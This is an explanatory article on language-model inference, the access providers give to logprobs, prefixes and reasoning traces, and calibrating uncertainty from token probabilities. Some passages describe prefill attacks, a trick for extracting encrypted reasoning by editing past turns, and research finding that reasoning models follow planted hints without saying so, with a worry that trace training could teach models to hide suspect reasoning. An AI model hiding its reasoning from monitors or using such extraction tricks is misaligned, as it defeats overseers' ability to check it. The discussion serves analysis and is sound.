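# Language model interfaces that expose uncertainty, token selection and internal representations

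## How a language model produces text, and where an interface can open the process

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A program around the network picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots write all their text by repeating these steps. Most software reaches commercial models through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the provider's servers answer. Usually the customer sends text and receives only text, without the probabilities and rejected alternatives that exist briefly on the provider's servers.

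Researchers and developers have proposed interfaces that would let outside programs read some of these intermediate results, and in some cases change them before the computation continues. The steps of inference, the process of running a trained model, determine what such an interface can offer. One short request can illustrate all of these steps. Suppose a user sends the words "The capital of Australia is". The correct continuation is Canberra, though people often mistakenly answer Sydney. The numbers in this example are invented and small enough to check on a calculator.

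### From text to hidden states

The network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words that each have a fixed number in the model's vocabulary. The five words of the prompt might become the tokens numbered 12, 871, 9, 3350 and 14. Languages other than English usually need more tokens per word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, gives the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

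In a chat product, the provider also adds text before the tokenizer runs. It inserts markers for who is speaking and puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, in front of the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin count 1,700 words in the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model, so a five-word question can be a tiny part of the input. An interface could show the user the full token sequence. It could also accept token numbers directly, or accept an answer prefix, in which the user writes the opening words of the reply and the model must continue from them.

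Next, the model replaces each token number with a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking up the matching row of a table called the embedding matrix. It also has to represent word order, and the simplest method is to add a second vector for the token's position. A vector can hold any values, including ones that match no token in the model's limited vocabulary, so a user with access to this step could supply a vector prompt, a sequence of learned vectors in place of words. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization*, a position paper, argues that providers should accept such input.

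The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the previous year's draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give 12 to 96 or more as the usual number. Each layer does two things to the vector at every position, and adds the result of each to what was already there:

- Attention brings in information from other tokens. The layer computes three further vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the closer the match, the more of the matching token's value it adds. At the word "is", a useful layer would draw heavily on "capital" and "Australia".
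- A small feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately, without looking at the others.

A token's hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector that represents the token after a given layer. At first the vector encodes little more than the token's meaning out of context, and later layers add information from the context. By the last layer, the hidden state at "is" contains what the model has extracted from the whole prompt to predict the next word.

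An outsider could read a model's hidden states, though they contain a lot of data. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download, has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, which makes about two million numbers per token, or 4 megabytes at two bytes each. An outsider could also change the hidden states while the model runs. Users can add a vector, called a steering vector, to shift the model's behaviour, and researchers set chosen parts to zero to find out what those parts contribute.

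A provider can grant permission to change a model's internal values separately from permission to read them. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that a researcher can zero out part of a model without knowing the values that were there. Probes are small classifiers that learn to detect a property, such as a likely error, from a model's hidden states. A provider could let a researcher train one without handing over the raw numbers.

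### From the last hidden state to a word

To predict the next token the model needs only one of all these vectors, the last-layer hidden state of the last token. Call it h. The model multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result z is a list of logits, one raw score for each possible next token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Many models reuse the embedding matrix to compute the logits, so the same table turns tokens into vectors at the start and a vector into token scores at the end.

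Suppose h has two entries, (1, 2), and only four tokens can come next: Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, and an end marker that stops the reply. If Canberra's row in W is (1, 1), its logit is 1×1 + 1×2 = 3. If the rows for Sydney, Melbourne and the end marker are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1), their logits are 2, 1 and 0.

Scores of this kind are not yet probabilities, since they do not add up to 1. The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

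p(token) = exp(z of that token / T) ÷ sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which the user can often set. At T = 1 it has no effect, and the four exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Their sum, taken before rounding, is 31.19, so Canberra's probability is 20.09 ÷ 31.19 = 0.644. The logprob is the natural logarithm of that probability, here −0.440.

| Token | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Logprob, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2 | Logprob, T = 2 |
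|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.644 | −0.440 | 0.455 | −0.787 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.237 | −1.440 | 0.276 | −1.287 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.087 | −2.440 | 0.167 | −1.787 |
| End marker | 0 | 0.032 | −3.440 | 0.102 | −2.287 |

Logprobs are always zero or negative, and a value near zero means near certainty. At T = 1, the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the two logits, which is 1 between neighbours in this table. The softmax removes the logits' overall level, so adding 5 to all four logits leaves every probability the same. A complete list of logprobs therefore determines the logits up to a single unknown additive constant.

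A temperature of 2 halves every logit before the softmax, which flattens the distribution without changing the order of the candidates. Canberra's probability falls from 0.644 to 0.455, so the model is now more likely than not to choose something other than the right answer. The end marker becomes three times as likely to be chosen first, which would leave the reply empty. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and at 0.5 Canberra would rise to 0.865. Designers and users of an interface that returns logprobs need to know whether they are computed before or after temperature is applied. At temperature 2, Canberra's logprob is −0.440 before and −0.787 after.

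Finally, the serving software chooses one token. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin describe its output as generic and often repetitive, which is why most systems instead sample at random, giving each token a chance equal to its probability. If the four probabilities are laid end to end from 0 to 1, a random draw of 0.5 selects the token whose segment contains 0.5. That token is Canberra at temperature 1, where Canberra's segment runs from 0 to 0.644, but Sydney at temperature 2, where Canberra's segment ends at 0.455. In either case the user sees one word, with no sign of how close the alternatives were in probability.

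An interface could expose the logits, the logprobs, or only the top-k logprobs, those of the k most probable tokens. Interfaces that return any of these values usually return only a short list, partly because the full distribution is large. *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (Gim and Zhong, 2025) estimates that the distribution for GPT-4, which has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, takes roughly 200 kilobytes per position. At that size, a 500-token reply would come with about 100 megabytes of probabilities.

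On the writing side, the user could set the temperature or replace the selection rule. A logit bias is a number that the user adds to one token's logit to make that token more or less likely. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every token that would break a required format or grammar. Changes at this late point are precise, since a bias on Sydney leaves the other three logits unchanged, but a change to the hidden state can affect several logits at once. If a user adds the vector (1, −1) to h, the logits become 3, 1, 2 and 3. Sydney and Melbourne swap places, and the end marker ties with Canberra, which the user may not have wanted.

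### The loop, and what the server remembers

Suppose the draw picked Canberra. The server appends it to the prompt and runs the model again for the next token. The last hidden state might now be (2, −2), which gives logits of 0 for Canberra, −2 for Sydney, 2 for Melbourne and 6 for the end marker. The end marker then has a probability of 0.979, and if the server selects it, the reply is complete. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its steps, 0.644 × 0.979 = 0.631. In logprobs the product becomes a sum, −0.440 − 0.021 = −0.461. The main practical reason for working with logarithms is that multiplying hundreds of probabilities soon produces numbers too small to handle comfortably.

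If the model had sampled Sydney, it would have continued from there. The ordinary loop has no step for removing a token, although the model may write a correction later.

The server does not need to run the whole text through the network again for every new token. In models of this kind, each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server stores them in a KV cache and computes only the newest position. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 100, the server processes 1,099 token positions with the cache, compared with 104,950 without it. If an earlier token changes, the server must recompute everything from that token on.

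Providers normally manage this cache with a general policy, such as discarding whatever has gone unused the longest. Gim and Zhong give the example of a code editor that requests a completion at every keystroke. Its programmer may be able to predict much better than the server which text will be reused. An interface could let users choose what the cache keeps, or copy the cache to generate several continuations of the same text. Gim and Zhong propose letting users control the whole generation loop by sending an inference program, code that runs inside the model server and directs how the model produces tokens.

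Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, use the same loop for both. Many providers hide the reasoning trace or replace it with a summary, but its tokens have logprobs and hidden states just as the answer's tokens do.

### The openings, step by step

| Step | Reading: what an outsider could see | Writing: what an outsider could change |
|---|---|---|
| Text to tokens | The exact token sequence, including text the provider adds | The token numbers; an answer prefix |
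| Tokens to vectors | The embedding vector of each token | Vector prompts in place of words |
| Vectors through the layers | Hidden states and attention weights, or only the output of a probe | Steering vectors; zeroing of chosen parts |
| Last hidden state to logits | Raw logits | Logit bias; constrained decoding |
| Logits to probabilities | Logprobs, for every token or for the top k | Temperature |
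| Selection of one token | The chosen token and its rank among the candidates | The selection rule |
| Repetition | The reasoning trace; what the KV cache holds | Stopping, going back and branching; what the cache keeps; an entire inference program |

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, is not in the table because it changes the model itself rather than a single run.

### Who is on the outside

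Application code is the largest group of users. A booking system or a code editor passes the model's output to other software, most of which cannot parse free prose. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how parsing code grew when developers had only text to work with. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, began with 80 lines of code for interpreting structured replies and ended up with over a thousand, much of it for retrying and repairing bad replies. The core of a constrained decoder takes about 200 lines, but it needs access to the logits.

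Monitoring tools watch a system in use and flag replies that look wrong or dangerous; for them the reading column matters most. Routers choose between models, typically trying a cheap one first and passing on the questions it seems likely to get wrong. A router with a threshold of 0.8 would compare it with Canberra's 0.644 and send the question to a stronger model. (Whether 0.644 really means right 64% of the time is a matter of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency of being right.)

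Bucknall and Trager found that many tests of model behaviour require only prompts and replies, while work on how models function internally often requires both reading and changing hidden states. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access for outside evaluators. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as logprobs, embeddings or hidden states. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still largely decide how much access to give the auditors who check their safety claims.

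For all these groups, access is mainly a problem with hosted closed models, whose parameters stay on the provider's servers. The provider decides whether to offer the access described in each cell of the table, and providers differ in what they offer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which gives them every kind of access in the table. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* concludes from this contrast that closed providers withhold such features because of policy, not a technical limit. That is hard to dispute for answer prefixes or the logprobs of twenty candidates, but less obvious for full distributions and hidden states, which would require the provider to send megabytes for every token or run the user's code next to the model.

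Using every opening also requires hardware that can run the model. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many users of open-weight models therefore rent them through a hosting company's API, which limits them to what that API exposes.

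## What model providers expose today, and what critics ask them to add

In November 2026, outsiders had less access to the steps of inference in the strongest closed models than in the models the same companies sold two years earlier. The table below shows the access available at that date. The OpenAI rows come mainly from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers moving to the company's current models, and the Anthropic row mainly from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The Google row comes from O'Reilly's article, which appeared earlier in 2026 and may be out of date. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

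| Provider and models | Logprobs | Logit bias | Answer prefix | Enforced output format | Reasoning trace | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | — | No | JSON schemas; grammars for tool inputs | Summary | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 per position, only with reasoning off | — | No | JSON schemas; grammars for tool inputs | Summary | None |
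| Anthropic: current Claude models | None | — | No | JSON schemas, including for tool inputs | Nothing by default; summary on request | None |
| Google: Gemini | Up to 20 per position | — | — | JSON schemas | Summary | None |
| Open-weight models through a host | Varies by host | Varies by host | Varies by host | Varies by host | Varies by host | — |
| Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | Every token | Yes | Yes | Any grammar | Full | Yes |

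The current OpenAI guide does not mention logit bias. In August 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, listed logit bias, logprobs and temperature among the settings that reasoning models did not accept. Hosts of open-weight models often withhold features that the models support. On OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints returned logprobs. The table leaves out the hosted services of xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, so it cannot show how common each restriction is across the industry.

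### OpenAI's logprobs since 2024

Published claims about OpenAI's logprobs contradict each other, mainly because they describe different models. O'Reilly writes that OpenAI no longer provides logprobs for GPT-5 models, which is correct for the first ones, released in August 2025. Contributors to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, traced the lack of logprobs back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. One of them had used logprobs to decide how far to trust answers that a model drew from retrieved documents, but had to remove this check after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini because it stopped working.

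The next release, GPT-5.1, partly reversed this. It came out in November 2025 with a new default reasoning setting, "none", according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). With reasoning off, the model returned logprobs again, although OpenAI did not announce the change.

Access then became erratic. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the logprob of the chosen token, but requests for two or more candidates worked only on GPT-5.1 and produced a server error on the others. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 candidates while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. This looks like a fault rather than a removal, because the failed requests returned a generic error with a suggestion to retry, whereas the first GPT-5 models had returned a message that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

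A program that receives only the sampled token's logprob cannot determine how the model distributed the remaining probability. Suppose the model in the earlier example samples Sydney. The logprob of −1.440 means that the model gave Sydney a probability of 24%, but the program cannot tell whether Canberra had 64%, as it did here, or hundreds of unlikely tokens shared the remainder.

In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer reported that GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs for a plain reply but none when the request included a JSON schema. GPT-4.1, an older model, returned them with a schema too. The developer wanted the model to label texts in a fixed JSON format and to use the logprobs as a confidence score for each label. Classification is one of the most obvious uses for logprobs, and it usually needs a fixed format.

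OpenAI currently explicitly requires developers to remove logprobs, temperature and top-p (a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens) from any request to a GPT-6 model unless reasoning is off. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they never return logprobs, and the changelog confirms this for Astra. The guide implies but does not guarantee that the three other models return logprobs when reasoning is off. O'Reilly's statement is therefore too broad. A July 2026 claim that most providers return only the chosen token's logprob is also too broad if it is meant to cover OpenAI and Google, though a developer who tested GPT-5.2 during the fault would have received only that logprob.

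When OpenAI does return logprobs, they may not be the values the model computed. A contributor to the first thread claims, without giving evidence, that OpenAI runs a separate softmax for them, which hides special tokens and masks the probability of any sampled token outside the top 20. The claim is still a good reason for providers to document how they produce logprobs.

### What Anthropic removed

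By O'Reilly's account, Anthropic has never offered logprobs, so the features its customers have lost are mostly ways to control the output. The clearest example is the answer prefix, which let a developer write the start of the model's response. A developer who wanted JSON could write the opening brace, and the model had to continue from there. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique for skipping preambles, enforcing formats such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. In January 2025 Anthropic extended the feature to requests that use tools.

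Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, dropped support for letting developers write the start of the model's reply. Newer models return an error if the request contains such a prefix. In its migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. This gives developers less control, because a model can disregard an instruction to begin with a brace, while a prefix guarantees that the reply begins with one. For JSON, structured outputs are a better substitute because they force the reply to fit a schema. Anthropic made them generally available a week before it launched Opus 4.6. They do not help a developer who wants to keep the first half of a good answer and regenerate the rest.

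Anthropic next removed control over sampling. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, the API rejects any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k (which restricts sampling to the k most probable tokens). In August Anthropic removed all three settings from its Python library. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, also rejected forced tool calls, where the developer requires the model to call a tool instead of replying in text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to explain in the prompt when a tool applies.

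The release notes do not give a reason for the sampling restriction, but a warning in them points to one possible motive, which is protecting watermarks. Anthropic now puts a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, in text from several of its models. It warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark if the request changes the sampling settings.

OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile added higher-level features. In October 2026, OpenAI launched a Decisions API that returns typed answers to up to 400 questions per request. OpenAI says it is ten times faster than its main API. Anthropic reports how many tokens a model used for reasoning, and both companies explain why a request failed to reuse the prompt cache. Developers whose tasks fit one of these features may not need lower-level access, but others have fewer options than before.

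### The demands in *Don't Blame the Model*

O'Reilly argues that developers often blame a model for unreliable behaviour that they could correct with a better interface. The article asks closed providers for the following:

1. Full reasoning traces at all times. Providers would handle unsafe content in a trace as they handle it in the answer.
2. At least the top 20 logprobs for every token of the output, including the trace.
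3. Constrained decoding for any format that a developer can describe, instead of JSON alone.
4. Control over the model's side of the conversation, so that a developer can write the opening of a reply, stop it midway and branch it into several continuations.
5. A separate endpoint for advanced users, if these features would clutter the standard one.

Sending the logprobs would add little data to a reply. At four bytes for a token's number and four for its logprob, 20 candidates take 160 bytes per position, or 80 kilobytes for a 500-token reply, compared with about 100 megabytes for the full distributions. Twenty candidates are enough to show when two answers have similar probabilities, though O'Reilly concedes that they are often too few for a classification task with many labels.

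Including the trace matters because the probabilities in the answer alone can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model's reasoning reaches Canberra in seven runs out of ten and Sydney in the other three. In every run, it may then write its chosen city with a probability of 0.999. The uncertainty appears only in the trace, at the points where the runs diverged. But a list of candidate tokens reveals the text, so a provider that hides its traces cannot return logprobs for them. Providers therefore cannot fully meet the second demand without meeting the first.

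O'Reilly points out that the mechanism behind JSON output could also enforce XML, fill in blanks or restrict a chess program to legal moves. Regular expressions, which describe simple text patterns, could specify some of these constraints. They cannot describe structures nested to any depth, such as JSON, so a general feature would need formal grammars. The open-source libraries Guidance and Outlines already support these, and OpenAI supports them for tool inputs, which meets part of the need. O'Reilly also notes that forcing a model to write JSON may make its answers worse, which is an argument for letting developers choose a format that suits the task.

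The fourth demand, to let developers write the start of a model's answer, would make corrections cheaper. If a 1,000-token reply goes wrong in its last 200 tokens, a developer could supply the first 800 as a prefix and regenerate only the rest. Attackers could also write the first words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. O'Reilly accepts that such attacks work very well even against the best open-weight models, but replies that many companies already screen prompts with classifiers and could screen prefixes too. That is plausible, but allowing prefixes would still remove a second defence, the model's own refusal, which can stop harmful requests that the classifier misses.

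The history of the smaller items supports O'Reilly's claim that providers withhold them as a matter of policy. Anthropic offered answer prefixes to paying customers until early 2026, and OpenAI still appears to return logprobs on GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off.

The further claim that many of the changes would take almost no work is less convincing. Features interact, as they did for the developer whose logprobs vanished when the request included a schema. Ten on/off options make 1,024 combinations, and a provider has to test or forbid many of them. For models that always reason, the provider also has to decide whether an answer prefix takes effect before or after the reasoning. A prefix applied before it may lead the model to justify words it did not choose, while one applied afterwards may contradict the model's conclusion. These are ordinary engineering problems, and a separate endpoint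 would contain them, but providers would still have to solve them.

### The case for hiding tokens

The strongest argument for a simpler interface comes from the Prompt API, not from concerns about attackers or rivals. This API lets a web page query a language model built into the browser, which usually runs on the user's own device. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) lists it as available to web pages from Chrome 148.

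Web Machine Learning, the group that drafts the Prompt API, set out to hide tokenization, system messages and control tokens as far as possible. According to MDN's reference page *Prompt API*, this means web developers do not have to handle the differences between one browser's model and another's. Under the group's draft specification, a web page can send text, images or audio, require a particular response format, and measure how much of the model's input limit a prompt would use, but it cannot access the tokens or their probabilities.

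Domenic Denicola, who worked on the design for Chrome, explains that code using a web interface should work in every browser and keep working for many years. When he wrote, Chrome used the model Gemini Nano and Microsoft's Edge used Phi-4-mini. Tokens do not carry over between models, so a logit bias on token 871, which would suppress "capital" in the previous section's example, would suppress some unrelated word fragment in a model with a different vocabulary. A confidence threshold tuned on one model might be far too strict for another.

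Models from a single provider can differ in the same way. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and later models that use it produce roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than models before Opus 4.7. Any program with stored token numbers or fixed token budgets would have needed changes.

Denicola gives an example of how a provider benefits from hiding its method. Chrome's translation API accepts a request to translate from Japanese to Korean, but the browser translates through English and downloads two language packs. Because the API hides this step from web pages, Chrome can later switch to a direct method without breaking them. The Prompt API did expose two sampling settings, temperature and top-k, but Denicola calls that choice somewhat arbitrary because it reflected the first models that Chrome and Edge used. By May 2026, Google offered sampling settings to web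 pages only in a separate trial.

This is a good argument against making every program deal with tokens, but a much weaker one against offering them to the programs that want them. Denicola's own interface, which is designed to be portable, gives each message an optional prefix field, a feature that Anthropic has dropped. Another example is Open Responses, a specification that OpenAI announced in January 2026 for software that works with several providers. Its *Reference Endpoints* (2026) includes an optional setting for how many of the most likely tokens to return at each position, with their logprobs.

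Providers do not have to support optional settings, which can lead to problems such as the empty lists from GPT-5.1. Programs therefore need a way to check for support in advance. The browser APIs let a page check whether a combination of options is available before it creates a session, and Anthropic's API reports which features each model accepts. A provider could list logprobs and prefixes in the same way, and programs that do not use them could ignore them.

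An interface can also be too simple. Denicola reports that one web developer found the Prompt API about a year behind the interfaces of hosted models.

### Who should see the reasoning

Reasoning traces are the most contested item on O'Reilly's list. With a full trace, a developer can tell whether a model misread the question, made a bad inference or sampled the wrong final token by chance, faults that need different remedies. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the trace shows that the model took "capital" to mean "largest city", the developer should reword the prompt. If the reasoning supports Canberra throughout, running the request again will probably fix the answer. A summary of the trace may leave out the sentence that would have identified the fault.

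A trace is only useful for this purpose if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The computation takes place in the hidden states, and nothing in the generation loop forces the trace to describe it accurately. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by planting hints in test questions, and found that reasoning models often followed a hint without mentioning it in the trace. A trace with no obvious errors is therefore only weak evidence that the reasoning was sound, though an obvious error is still good evidence of a fault. The same limit applies to summaries of traces, which can also leave out things the trace included.

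Providers have restricted access to models' reasoning in stages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed its reasoning step by step in February 2025. Three months later, the Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. From Opus 4.7 on, Anthropic has returned no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. According to Anthropic's notes for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the raw text is never available. Attempts to extract it can trigger a refusal in the category "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI also returns only summaries and, according to O'Reilly, requires a government ID from customers who want them.

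Anthropic's main stated reason for hiding Claude's reasoning is to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's output. The API does not keep the conversation between turns, so the customer's program sends everything back each time, including the encrypted reasoning, which the server decrypts for the model to read. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a customer could get around the encryption by editing the earlier messages to make Claude print the decrypted reasoning.

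The API now checks that everything before an encrypted block is unchanged since the model produced the block. If anything has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the block dropped. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and then to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic acknowledges that honest developers also edit earlier turns, to shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. It offers replacements for some of these techniques, and warns that dropping the blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens a model uses. The company writes that distillers use thousands of fake accounts, and that a copied model may have Claude's abilities but not its safeguards. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in stopping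 distillers, and its article gives no figures for how much the check reduces copying. O'Reilly accepts that distillation is a real risk, but warns that secrecy may drive developers to open models. It cites DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rose to the top of the US app stores and became popular with researchers.

Encrypted reasoning can also contain private information. On four of Anthropic's newest models, only the account that produced an encrypted reasoning block, or a linked account, can reuse it. A leaked transcript from these models therefore does not expose the encrypted reasoning it contains.

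The other argument for secrecy concerns safety. If customers can read every trace, the provider has a strong incentive to train the model to write traces that look acceptable. The model might then learn to leave out suspect reasoning while still acting on it, and anyone who monitors traces for misbehaviour would lose a warning. O'Reilly mentions this argument only briefly, as a wish to let the model reason uncensored. Its first demand is that providers treat violations in a trace just as they treat violations in an answer. If that means training the model to avoid them, it creates the same pressure to hide suspect reasoning. A provider could instead filter what customers see and keep traces out of training, which would preserve the warning but give distillers nearly everything they want.

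## Turning token probabilities into an uncertainty estimate

A program that receives logprobs still has to decide what to do with the answer. It can act on the answer, ask the user a question, or pass the case on to a person or a larger model. The decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right, and a logprob gives only the probability of a token. Developers usually bridge the gap in four steps:

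1. Choose the event whose probability matters. It may be a label (this email asks for a refund), a fact (the date in a summary) or a whole answer. For the date, only the tokens of the date count.
2. Compute a score from the logprobs at those positions.
3. Calibrate the score on held-out data, meaning questions with known answers that played no part in designing the system.
4. Set thresholds for acting, asking and passing on, according to what each mistake costs.

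If the label takes up a single token, the score can simply be that token's probability. For a longer answer the obvious choice is the sequence logprob, the sum of the logprobs of all its tokens. Length normalisation divides this sum by the number of tokens, so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long. Entropy also takes account of the candidates that the model did not choose:

H = −(sum of p × ln p over all tokens)

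Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest, at ln N, when N tokens are equally likely. It is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm has base 2 (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The four candidates in the Canberra example have an entropy of 0.95 nats, out of a possible 1.39. Developers can compute such scores with the open-source toolkit LM-Polygraph, whose `lm_polygraph.utils.api_with_uncertainty` module works with any API that returns logprobs in OpenAI's format, including logprobs saved from earlier requests.

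### Calibration and thresholds

Suppose a company tests its email classifier on 100 emails that staff have already labelled. The model gave 60 of its labels an average probability of 0.95, and 48 of those (80%) were right. It gave the other 40 an average of 0.65, and 24 of those (60%) were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

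ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.11

The crudest correction is to read every score near 0.95 as 0.80. Temperature scaling is a smoother one that divides the logits by a constant T, chosen to make the resulting probabilities fit the held-out answers as well as possible. According to *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated and that this simple step largely fixed the problem. A user who has the logprobs of every label can do the same without the logits, because dividing the logprobs by T and applying the softmax gives the same result.

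A low ECE can be misleading. If the classifier gave every email 0.80 and was right 80% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which emails to check. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn about this case in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* and recommend plotting the scores as well. Another safeguard is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a useless one, such as the constant 0.80. AUROC doesn't measure calibration (halving every score leaves it unchanged), so a developer needs both measures.

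The confidence thresholds follow from the costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs $20, a clarifying question costs $1 and prevents four in five errors, and a staff member costs $3 per email and makes no mistakes. If the probability of error is q, the average cost in dollars is 20q for acting, 1 + 4q for asking, and 3 for passing the email to staff. Acting is cheapest when q is below 1/16, and passing the email to staff is cheapest when q is above 1/2. The program should therefore act when its confidence (1 − q) is above about 0.94, ask when it is between 0.5 and 0.94, and pass the email to staff when it is below 0.5.

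If the company skipped calibration, the program would act on the 60 emails that scored around 0.95. Twelve of those emails are mislabeled, which would cost $240. Asking about all 60 would cost $108.

### What a truncated list leaves open

A user who receives only the top-k logprobs cannot compute the exact entropy. Suppose the interface returns three probabilities, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. These three tokens contribute 0.329 + 0.361 + 0.150 = 0.840 nats to the entropy. The rest depends on how the remaining 0.10 of probability is distributed among the other 99,997 tokens.

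The entropy is lowest when the remaining probability is as concentrated as possible. No hidden token can have a probability above 0.05, or it would have been in the top three, so the minimum occurs with two hidden tokens at 0.05 each. They add 2 × 0.150 = 0.300 nats, for a total of 1.14 nats.

The entropy is highest when all 99,997 tokens have equal shares of about one in a million. They then add 0.10 × ln(99,997 ÷ 0.10) = 1.38 nats, for a total of 2.22. The same three numbers could therefore come from a model that divides its probability among five words or from one that spreads a tenth of it evenly over the 99,997 tokens.

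Researchers fill the gap in different ways:

- Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, leave the hidden tokens out, which gives 0.84 here.
- *HALT* (2026), a method for detecting false statements, rescales the visible probabilities so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.83.
- *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in scanned text, treats all hidden tokens as one, which gives 1.07.

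All three results are below 1.14, the lowest possible value. A program can still use them to rank answers if it uses the same formula and k throughout, but a threshold tuned on one formula will not work with another.

With 20 candidates the gap is usually smaller. *HALT* reports that the top 20 held 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. With the same vocabulary, a missing 5% could add at most 0.73 nats, and a missing 0.3% at most 0.05. Moslonka and colleagues found that the median probability missing after ten candidates was below 0.0001 across 180,000 tokens from a Mistral model. However, most tokens are easy to predict, so the median is a poor guide to the few uncertain positions where the estimate matters. Still, their detector stopped improving at eight to ten candidates in one test, so an API that returns 20 probably gives enough for this purpose.

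### Why a probable token can be a wrong answer

Even a complete distribution describes what the model is likely to write, which can differ from what is likely to be true. The simplest of several reasons is that one answer has many wordings. For example, a model may answer a question about France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*). Suppose a model writes "Canberra" with probability 0.40, "It's Canberra" with 0.25, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.15 and "Sydney" with 0.20. Its total probability for Canberra is 0.80, twice that of the most probable wording. The top-k list does not help much, because it shows alternatives to each chosen token but not the sentences that would have followed them.

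Developers can avoid this problem by restricting the answer to a fixed set of labels. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) ends the prompt just before the answer and compares the logprobs of the points on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9. The entropy over those points tended to be higher for ambiguous items. Formatting still matters, because "Paris" with and without a leading space can be two different tokens, which split the answer's probability.

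A token's probability can also be far from the frequency of the event it describes. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and drawing a card. They ran each prompt five times, then five more times with added wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every reply was a valid outcome, but both models answered "heads" in all ten coin flips, with a probability of at least 0.998, and "4" in all ten die rolls. GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die, while the correct probability is 0.167. DeepSeek's average probability for its chosen card was 0.994 when the prompt asked for a random one.

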